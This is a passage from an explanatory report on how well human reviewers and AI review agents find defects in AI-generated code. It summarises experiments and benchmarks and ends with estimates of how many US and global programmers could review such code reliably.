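Bappy and colleagues found no link between experience and success, and suggest that specific security knowledge and a habit of checking matter more. In the earlier security experiments, years of experience also predicted little. But this study could hardly have detected a link, because there were only two successes and nobody in the group had more than five years' experience.

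### Forty-four developers and no secure program

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professional developers complete two Java programs, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One program had to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other had to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets users give an application access to their data without revealing their password. For each task, 22 people used Copilot and 22 did not. The participants knew the researchers would assess security.

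| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection program worked | 22 | 22 |
| Gmail program worked | 10 | 20 |
| Connection used an outdated or unspecified encryption version | 19 | 18 |
| Connection accepted any security certificate | 2 | 1 |
| Connection didn't check the server's name | 22 | 22 |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Developer disagreed that the connection program was secure | 3 | 1 |
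| Developer disagreed that the Gmail program was secure | 5 | 2 |

Copilot helped people finish the harder task but made no significant difference to security. Across 88 self-assessments, only 11 recognised a program as insecure.

These results provide little evidence about how much developers differ, because every connection program lacked the check on the server's name. Without that check, an attacker can pose as the server using a certificate for a different site. The omission suggests that most of the group shared a gap in knowledge. If so, a second developer from this group would probably have missed the same omission in a colleague's code, although the experiment didn't test that.

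Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received advice about storing passwords and similar secrets, and stopped without acting on it. The other asked Copilot to double-check its work, and Copilot replaced code that accepted any certificate. The researchers later added a request to follow "security best practices" to 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption, but added the server-name check in only 42% of cases and did not mention several missing OAuth protections. Asking an AI about security can help a reviewer but may not make up for missing knowledge. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

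In both studies, people worked with an assistant rather than reviewing someone else's finished change. A person who has just spent half an hour getting a program to work may be reluctant to look for faults in it. But they also know what the code is for, which an independent reviewer has to work out.

### An AI label on human-written code

The eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* used independent reviewers. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before October 2021. In two of the files, a label attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the date and prompt. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

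Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. They spent about 5 more seconds (33%) on one six-line passage and 15 more seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage, but there was little difference for very short passages. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points. Short jumps usually indicate close, line-by-line reading, so the researchers concluded that participants took more time without reading more thoroughly.

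That conclusion depends on an indirect measure. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not count who found what, and they told participants they would not assess performance. Someone who reads every line twice may find more bugs without making shorter jumps. The article cites an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues, in which the time people spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. Reviewing time was also the strongest predictor of defects found in the jEdit experiment, so the label may have improved detection.

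The extra time may also have little to do with AI. The label highlighted the passage and supplied a prompt, and unlabelled passages had neither. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code, which takes longer. A label with a human author's name and a task description might have had the same effect.

Twelve of the 32 participants changed what they looked for in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logical errors. So two equally skilled reviewers could find different defects because they expect different mistakes from an AI.

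In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six code changes and varied whether the supposed author was a senior or a junior developer. The students' eye movements changed, but their performance did not differ significantly. The experiment was small and involved no AI label, so it only hints at what scoring the planted faults in the AI-label experiment might have shown.

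### Whether the defects are different

Labeling code as AI-written or human-written doesn't reproduce any real differences between the two. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that language models make faulty code look plausible because they build it by repeatedly adding the most probable next piece. Human mistakes have many causes, such as a lapse of attention or a misunderstood requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them. In a survey by the software company Sonar, which ITPro reported, 61% of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

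No study found so far has measured whether this polish makes reviewers miss more. Human-written flaws can also look plausible. Most reviewers in the 2021 security experiment missed the unchecked number of holiday days in an ordinary calculation. Some people are also more suspicious of AI-written code. A game developer in the eye-tracking experiment would assume that a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but saw the same complexity in AI code as an immediate warning sign.

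There is better evidence that AI-generated code has a different mix of defects from human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, which should make it easier to review, but it had more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk vulnerabilities. The human code had more maintainability problems. These AI systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the mix has probably changed since.

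AI-written code may also leave out necessary checks. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written C programs often don't check that data fits in the memory set aside for it. Such omissions are hard to notice. People leave out checks too. In the 44-developer experiment, none of the connection programs checked the server's name, whether or not the developer had used Copilot.

Passing tests is weak evidence that AI-written code is secure. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, in one benchmark, attacks succeeded against around half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly. In another, based on real projects, most of the working solutions by AI coding agents were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

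Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code GPT models wrote in real conversations with developers. The code was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as developers' own. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs back to merged pull requests. In every period compared, agent-written pull requests were less likely than human-written ones to have introduced a bug, though the difference was significant in only one period. Reviewers had already filtered these changes, and developers may give agents easier tasks, so the result doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes on the same work.

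Reviewers can't assume that AI-written code contains more or fewer defects than a colleague's. Detection rates depend more on the kind of defect than on the number. If AI-written code contains more missing checks and fewer typing errors, average detection rates will probably be lower than in experiments that planted obvious mistakes.

### Larger changes and less time to read them

AI also increases the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study, so this evidence is more recent than the experiments with GPT-4o.

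The median AI-labelled change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. At Mozilla, a change with ten times as many lines was about 23 percentage points more likely to contain a missed bug. If the same relationship held at this company, going from 41 to 66 lines would raise the chance of a missed bug by about 5 points. Part of that increase would be because longer changes contain more bugs, not because people review them less well.

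The growing number of changes probably matters more. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools came to review 84% of changes.

AI-labeled changes received about 9% more human comments than unlabeled changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The decline in written comments therefore seems to come from the workload, not from greater trust in AI.

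The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers don't reverse changes because of defects they haven't noticed. The company may also have applied the AI label more often to safer changes.

Human review of AI-generated code is also limited in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular projects. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of those with a recorded review, and people alone reviewed 10%. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Some people may have read changes without commenting.

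These pressures could widen the differences between reviewers at work even if their skills stay the same. Two people who do equally well in an experiment will catch very different shares of defects on the job if one has time to read each change and the other approves half of them unread.

### No author to ask

Reviewers often need to know why a line is there, and a developer who submits AI-written code may not be able to tell them. As Spinellis points out, programmers generally have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully by hand. With AI, they can accept a change that passes the automated tests while wrongly believing they understand it.

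The prompt can partly replace the author's explanation. One participant in the eye-tracking experiment used it to point out a discrepancy and ask whether the developer had intended what the AI produced. But a prompt contains only the request, so it doesn't explain design decisions the AI made by itself.

A reviewer can also ask an AI to explain the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) checked the accuracy of answers from Claude and Codex during work on a project written entirely by AI. About 10% of their explanations of how something worked or what had caused a fault were wrong. Because a response can make several points, 23% of Claude's responses and 22% of Codex's contained at least one inaccuracy. An AI scored the answers, and a researcher who rechecked about 400 of its verdicts agreed with at least 93% in each category. Human authors also misremember their code, but there is no comparable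 error rate for them, so it is unclear whether the AI explanations are worse.

Reviewers of AI-generated code have no author to question, and participants in the jEdit experiment could not question the author of the code they reviewed. In that respect, the experiment's results may apply better to AI-generated code than to a colleague's.

### Over-trust in AI-written code

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check their output too little. The concern that programmers are prone to it goes back to experiments with models much weaker than today's. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises three of them. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, developers using an OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences in security, and Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved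 security on the harder of two problems.

A later experiment by Serafini and colleagues came closer to testing detection. Its 76 participants worked with a version of ChatGPT that recommended MD5, the outdated password algorithm that one of the 2022 security experiments also used. *Helpful or Harmful?* reports that neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame participants' reliance on the AI. Bappy and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, reporting that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Both accounts can be true if the measures helped some participants but many others still used MD5.

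However, developers can also be overconfident without AI. In the 44-developer experiment, participants recognised that their program was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most participants misjudged the security of their work, but the experiment does not show that Copilot made their judgement worse.

Developers often express doubts about AI code. Most of the engineers in the 14-session study rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Sabouri and colleagues, who found that developers eventually kept only 52% of the AI's suggestions. They were hardly accepting suggestions blindly, but this figure doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were the faulty ones.

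People who generally distrust AI-generated code may still not check a particular change carefully. Bappy and colleagues observed that participants trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that a preference for quick results affected 19.3% of developers' actions involving AI, and a bias related to who made a suggestion affected 12.6%. These figures don't measure how many defects people missed, because a biased decision can still be correct.

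AI-written reviews can also mislead people. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which such reviews led expert developers to find a larger number of minor issues but no additional serious ones.

### Which earlier findings probably carry over

Luck will make a reviewer's score on only ten defects about equally unreliable whether AI or humans wrote the code, if the defects are similarly difficult. Reviewers probably also differ widely in which defects they find in AI-generated code, since they have done so with requirements documents, ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities. Missing checks should also be just as hard to notice, because the difficulty comes from the defect itself.

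How much reviewers differ on AI-generated code needs to be measured again. If AI models eliminate easy mistakes and leave only defects that almost nobody notices, the spread will shrink because most scores will be close to zero. It could grow if finding the remaining defects requires specialised knowledge that only some reviewers have.

Chromium OS reviewers' advantage with familiar authors may also change when an AI writes the code. Reviewers may learn the patterns in one model's code, but a new model may make different mistakes. Researchers also need to test how much a second reviewer adds. If plausible-looking AI code misleads most people in the same way, two reviewers will miss more of the same defects than the older experiments suggest.

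It is also unclear whether the best reviewers of colleagues' code are the best reviewers of AI-written code. Researchers could give the same professionals human-written and AI-written changes with defects of comparable difficulty, and label half of each kind as AI-written. This would separate the effect of the code from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. If each test were as reliable as one large jEdit change, chance would limit the correlation between the two scores to about 0.48, even if both kinds of code required exactly the same skill.

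## AI review agents and human reviewers on the same code

An AI review agent could make the choice of human reviewer matter less if it catches the defects that a weak reviewer misses. Whether this happens depends on how often agents and people miss the same defects, and on what people do after reading the agent's comments.

### What agents catch in past changes

Yang and colleagues released CRBugBench, their benchmark of caught and escaped defects, in October 2026. For the caught defects, they sampled up to 90 review discussions from each open-source project and had a language model discard those about style, tests and similar matters, which left 865. For the escaped defects, they traced later fixes back to the changes that caused the defects and dropped vague bug reports, which left 689. They drew 500 tasks of each kind, from 98 projects. Another 800 tasks came from two proprietary repositories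 at one large company.

In each task, the agent receives a copy of the repository as it stood at the time, without later history. It can search the code and run it, but it isn't told that the change contains a defect. It then writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. Three language models decide by majority vote whether each finding matches the known defect. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the top five findings matches. When the researchers checked 40 of the defects by hand, they judged 37 to be real and detectable, so even a perfect agent might score only a little over 90%.

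The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the open-source defects in its top five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older, caught 47.7%. The newer agent took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per change.

| Findings counted | Defects people caught before merging | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| Top 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Top 10 | 86.0% | 68.6% |

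These scores don't account for false reports. The agent listed about six findings per change, and only one could match the known defect. The others may have been real defects, trivial remarks or mistakes.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the proprietary code. Only 22.8% of its defects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop in performance. Some of the rest may be because the models were trained on popular open-source projects but not on this company's code.

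Agents using six leading models opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of their runs, but correctly identified the defect in only 56.2%. Some accepted what the author had written about the code. In a task from the testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that human reviewers are better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe defects. This comparison is shaky because the benchmark counts a defect as caught by human reviewers only if it came from the pre-merge set. Users are more likely to report a severe escaped defect than a trivial one, so the escaped set probably contains too many severe defects, which makes human reviewers look worse at finding them.

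### The 82.1% figure for people and agents together

Yang and colleagues report that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the defects. People caught all of the first 500 defects and none of the other 500, and the agent caught 64.2% of those that people missed:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

The 0.5 reflects the equal sampling of caught and escaped defects, not a measured human detection rate. The researchers acknowledge this but add that they found almost equal numbers of each when collecting the data. However, they limited how many discussions and fixes they took from each project, which may have produced this balance. Neither set includes defects that nobody has discovered yet.

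The combined figure depends heavily on the unknown human share. The table keeps the agent's two detection rates fixed and changes only the share that people catch:

| People alone | Agent alone | People and agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 71% |
| 50% | 72% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 93% |

The agent caught nearly two-thirds of the defects that had escaped human review, which is the more useful result. Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of defects, another finds 20%, and an agent finds 64% of whatever either misses. With the agent's help, the totals rise to 86% and 71%, and the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 14. The weaker reviewer still lets through twice as many defects, 29% compared with 14%. In practice, the gap might shrink further, because a weak reviewer misses more easy defects and an agent is likely to catch those. But the gap stays at 40 points for any type of defect that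 the agent never catches.

This calculation also assumes that people review just as carefully when they have an agent's findings in front of them.

### Real bugs that maintainers don't fix

Agents do less well when they have to search a whole program. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took the 1 January 2025 versions of 20 open-source projects and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten AI models audit the old code, a few files at a time. The best run found 20.8% of these bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of them.

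Most of the other findings were still real. A panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed about 85% of a sample of findings. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that neither side considered inconclusive.

The agents tended to find different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but only 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle some variant of input it was supposed to support made up 18.0% of the fixes but only 7.7% of the findings. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular computing environment or when someone looks at the program's output.

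PROBE shows that agents miss many bugs that matter to maintainers, but it doesn't show that human reviewers would have noticed them. Maintainers often learn about a bug because the program failed or a user complained, whereas the agents mostly read code. People who read the same files might produce a list of bugs much like the agents'.

Different agents also tend to miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times and compared nine of those runs with other models' results. The other models found 87% of the maintainer-fixed bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that all nine had missed. In CRBugBench, merging reviews from three different models helped no more than merging three reviews from the same model. A company that adds a second and third agent may therefore gain much less than the combined-detection formula for independent reviewers predicts.

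### Checking AI-written code

Companies increasingly use agents to review code that other agents wrote. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three newer Anthropic models as reviewers of 90 AI-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The models could write and run their own tests. All 90 changes had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a manual check of the results showed that 55 were wrong.

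Every model accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort settings, but even the best combination of model and setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes. The worst accepted 78%. False reports were less common, with the models rejecting correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%). The 45% may overstate the best reviewer's failure rate, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

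An agent can also review its own work. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases in which a developer's change worked as intended but introduced a defect that someone repaired, typically after about three months. They gave agents the original task without mentioning the defect. Across 11 models, 6% to 25% of attempts completed the task and avoided the defect.

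The original developers and their reviewers would score zero on this test, because the researchers selected only defects that they had let through. The result therefore shows that agents often repeat human oversights, but it doesn't show that agents are worse than people at anticipating problems.

The agents could usually repair these defects when given a description of them, with five of the models succeeding in 91% of cases on average. This resembles the security experiments, in which many people could recognise a vulnerability but didn't think to look for it. But telling agents to consider edge cases had mixed results. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 18% to 32% and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 5's.

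Asking agents to review their finished work had a cost:

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and avoided the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 with self-review | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with self-review | 70% | 24% |

Self-review prevented some of the later defects but also broke working code. A human reviewer therefore can't assume that a second pass by the same agent has made the change safer in every respect. Patel and colleagues did not test whether a different model would have reviewed the code better.

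### Developers who start from an AI review

The calculations for people and agents together add the agent's findings to what people would find alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when developers read an AI's review before writing their own. Yang and colleagues cite this experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

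The analysis covers 72 reviews by 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. They reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted between one and seven problems. Each of three conditions had 24 reviews. In the first, reviewers started with nothing. In the second, they started with a review by OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could edit, delete or add to. In the third, they started with a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers falsely said an AI had written.

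| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's list reported more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as significantly more serious than the extra ones GPT-4 suggested. There was no sign that AI reviews saved time, and the differences in time were not statistically significant.

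GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the reviewers who received them had independently found half of the problems, the combined total would have been about 71%, but the actual median was 50%. GPT-4 may have mostly pointed out problems that people would have found anyway, or people may have searched less once they had a list. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Reviewers with GPT-4's help concentrated on the lines it had flagged, and as a group they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked without it.

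The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. The published regression puts the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio at about 0.5 to 2. If half of unaided reviewers would find a problem, the share finding it with GPT-4's help could be anywhere from 33% to 66%. About two-thirds of the planted problems in Python and three-quarters of those in Java concerned maintainability, so the result is weak evidence about defects that make software behave wrongly.

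GPT-4 is also far behind current models. As late as 2025, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi) found that GitHub's AI reviewer made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style, on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. A current agent would give reviewers a much better list to start from, but that may also make them less inclined to look beyond it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's findings only after they have submitted their own, which would preserve what they find independently.

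### Whether AI help narrows the spread

No study found so far has tested whether AI reviews narrow the spread in detection rates between human reviewers. Tufano and colleagues compared the three conditions but did not analyse how much individuals differed within each. When reviewers received a complete list of the planted problems, most reported all of them, which left little room for differences. But this shows only that people will pass on correct findings when they receive all of them.

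An agent could narrow the spread between reviewers by raising weak reviewers to the level of strong ones, or by leading strong reviewers to stop searching and settle for the agent's list. The second effect would lose defects that the strong reviewers used to catch, so a useful experiment would have to report the average detection rate as well as the standard deviation. The same people would review comparable changes with and without an agent, and some of the agent's findings would be false.

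Including false findings matters because people also differ in how they judge an agent's work. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark of review agents, three expert developers separately labelled 60 AI reviews. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. If one reviewer dismisses a correct warning that another would act on, their results will differ even with the same help from the agent.

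People may also be more selective at work than in an experiment. Tufano's participants kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 listed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 300 open-source projects, found that developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. Neither figure measures how well people separate correct findings from false ones.

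### When people review the specification instead

If agents take over the search for coding mistakes, people can spend more time checking whether a program does the right thing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. These are developers' own impressions, and nobody has measured how much reviewers differ in judging design or intent.

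Agents need help knowing what code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a particular field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had exceeded its limits on both flying hours and flights, although exceeding either should have been enough. AI review caught anywhere from none to all of these bugs, depending on how easily the correct behavior could be inferred from the code. A reviewer who knows aviation might spot the maintenance mistake at once, and so might an agent with a written specification that states the rule.

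Machine-checked proofs extend this division of labour. A person or an AI writes a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the code satisfies it. A program called a proof checker then verifies every step. For the properties that the proof covers, nobody has to read the code line by line, so differences in reviewers' skill at reading code don't matter. But a person still has to check that the specification correctly describes what the program is meant to do.

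The holiday program from the security experiments shows why. If the specification requires the cost to equal the number of days multiplied by the daily price, the faulty program satisfies it for every input, including −3 days. The proof would succeed, and the company would still pay anyone who booked −3 days. To prevent this, somebody has to notice that the specification allows a negative number of days.

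People also differ in how well they notice such omissions. The NASA professionals inspected requirements documents, not code, and one found 6% of the planted defects while another found 93%. A formal specification can be much shorter and more precise than those documents, but reading it takes training. Companies that replace code review with proofs could therefore depend as much on who reviews the specification as they now do on who reviews the code.

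## How many programmers could review AI-generated code reliably

No study found so far has measured how well a representative sample of working programmers detects defects in AI-generated code. Any headcount has to be pieced together from workforce statistics, surveys and experiments on human-written code, by a calculation of this kind:

reliable reviewers = programmers employed × share who review code × share who know the language and field × share whose true detection rate exceeds a threshold × share of those who make acceptably few false reports

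Of the inputs to this estimate, only the number of programmers has been measured well, and only in some countries. The others have to be inferred from similar evidence or assumed.

### Counting programmers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,717,800 jobs for software developers in 2025 and 187,600 for quality assurance analysts and testers. Including the second group would raise the total by 11%. Testing experience was the best-supported predictor of success in the inspection experiments, which is a reason to include them, but many testers don't review code. The developer count excludes "computer programmers", which the bureau treats as a separate occupation.

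European figures cover a much wider group. The EU had 10.45 million information and communication technology specialists in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025*. This category includes people whose main job is to operate or maintain systems (EU Reporter, 2025), so many of them may never write a program.

Estimates of the number of professional developers worldwide differ widely. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*, a dashboard from a maker of programming tools, gives 20.8 million in 2025. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* estimates 48.4 million developers, but that includes amateurs. ShiftMag's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* breaks down a slightly earlier SlashData estimate, in which 36.5 million were professionals, 75% more than JetBrains' figure.

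JetBrains projects national statistics forward and fills in missing countries using others in the same region. In tests on past data, its estimates were off by an average of 14%, which is far too little to explain the gap between its figure and SlashData's. The two companies are probably counting different people. JetBrains' list of relevant US occupations includes statisticians and database administrators, while SlashData's sources include the number of accounts on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

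### Who reviews, and what they know

In JetBrains' data for India, 67% of professional developers (1,916,000 of 2,846,000) reviewed code in 2025. In its 2024 figures, the share was 61%. Applying these shares to the US is an inference, since Indian and US developers may have different duties.

The share may also be out of date, because a developer who asks an AI agent for code has to decide whether to accept it. If that counts as reviewing, nearly every programmer who uses an agent is a reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in a sample of open-source projects were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

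A reviewer also has to know the language the code is written in, and the share of programmers who do varies by language. In the Indian data, 42% of developers named Java as one of up to three main languages, and 56% had used it in the past year. About 19% worked on finance software. If Java were equally common in every field, about 8% of developers would work in finance and have Java as a main language. The true share may well be higher, since some fields favour particular languages.

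### The choice of threshold

How many reviewers count as reliable depends mostly on the detection rate required. The table shows the share of reviewers above each threshold if true detection rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 40%. The middle column uses the illustrative Beta(5, 7.5) curve from the discussion of chance, and the others use curves with less or more variation between reviewers.

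| True detection rate above | Standard deviation 9 points | Standard deviation 13 points | Standard deviation 18 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 15% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| 80% | almost none | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% of defects found cuts the number of reliable reviewers in the middle column by a factor of 16, though a reviewer at the 70% threshold still misses three defects in ten. Any plausible correction to the workforce statistics would change the number by less.

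On the middle curve, about ten of the 1.15 million US developers who review code would meet a 90% threshold, if the Indian share applies. This estimate is very unreliable because the experiments behind the curve had only a few dozen participants each, so they provide almost no information about the best reviewer in a thousand, let alone in a hundred thousand.

### Low, middle and high cases

Suppose the question is how many US software developers could reliably review a change to a Java program.

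| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers employed | 1,717,800 | 1,717,800 | 1,717,800 | Measured |
| Share who review code | 61% | 67% | 100% | Low and middle inferred from India, high assumed |
| Share who know the language and field | 8% | 42% | 56% | Inferred from India |
| Average true detection rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | Assumed, in light of older experiments |
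| Standard deviation of true rates | 9 points | 13 points | 18 points | Low assumed, others inferred from experiments |
| Share with acceptably few false reports | 50% | 75% | 100% | Assumed |
| **Reliable at a 50% threshold** | **about 6,000** | **about 84,000** | **about 284,000** | |
| **Reliable at a 70% threshold** | **about 25** | **about 5,200** | **about 59,000** | |

The low case includes only programmers who know finance as well as Java, and the high case includes anyone who has used Java in the past year. The calculation treats the inputs as unrelated, so it assumes, for example, that Java programmers are as likely as other programmers to review code and as good at it.

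If developers review only code in their own language and field, the language requirement no longer applies. In the middle case, about 200,000 people would then qualify at the 50% threshold and 12,000 at 70%, or 12% and 0.7% of US software developers. Applying the same shares worldwide gives about 2.4 million and 150,000 people with JetBrains' global total, or 4.2 million and 260,000 with SlashData's count of professionals.

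The estimates at the 70% threshold range from 25 to 59,000 programmers, so the true number is effectively unknown. The middle case comes from moderate assumptions and is not a best estimate with a known margin of error. But even in the high case, most programmers who know Java fall below the 50% threshold.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The assumed average of 40% may be too high. Professionals in the Australian inspection experiment found 36% of the defects, and participants in the jEdit experiment found 35% of those in each large change. If the average is 35% and the spread is about the same, the share of reviewers who find more than 50% of defects falls from 23% to 13%, and the share who find more than 70% falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. The true average could be even lower, because volunteers may be better than the average reviewer and many of the weaker reviewers dropped out of the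 jEdit experiment.

Familiarity with the code raises the estimate, because most experiments used programs that participants had never seen, while at work people mostly review code they know. Raising the average true detection rate by 10 points, to 50%, would put about 7% of reviewers above the 70% threshold, and raising it by 20 points would put 24% there. No experiment has measured how much familiarity raises detection, but it could increase the number of reliable reviewers more than tenfold.

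The tests are also old or use older kinds of code. None of the estimates of how much reviewers differ comes from AI-written code. If its defects are more often missing checks, which are hard to notice, the average share that reviewers find could be well below 35%. Participants in an experiment are also probably more alert than reviewers at work.

The number of programmers who could reliably find vulnerabilities depends heavily on what they have been told to do. In the 2022 security experiment, telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities raised the average detection rate from 12% to 54%. If the estimated standard deviation of 28 points is right, about a third of the instructed reviewers had true rates above 70% for flaws like the two in that experiment. The number of people who can find vulnerabilities when asked may therefore be many times the number who find them during ordinary review.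 That higher number would apply to familiar flaws such as outdated password protection, but not to an obscure one such as a failure to check the number of holiday days. Training might raise the numbers further, but the security experiments didn't test its effect.

The calculation covers people working alone. The best AI review agent found 64% of escaped defects in open-source projects. If an agent finds the same share of the defects a person misses, anyone with a true detection rate of at least 17% reaches a combined rate of 70%. On the middle curve, that is 97% of reviewers. This estimate assumes that people search as carefully when they can see an agent's findings, which they may not. A company using an agent would benefit most from reviewers who catch the defects it misses, but nobody has counted how many people can do that.

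### Whether there are enough reviewers

The amount of code to review is growing much faster than the workforce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares how work changed at firms after they adopted AI with how it changed over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, including code changes, tasks, calendar events and the use of AI tools. The comparison is sound if the firms would have followed similar trends without AI.

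The August 2026 version covered 718 firms. AI agents increased pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%, but the number of tasks that teams completed and put into use did not increase by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton attributed the shortfall to review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

They updated the paper in November, with data on 720,542 developers at 655 firms, a sample that Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also describes. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, lists the new estimates:

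| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

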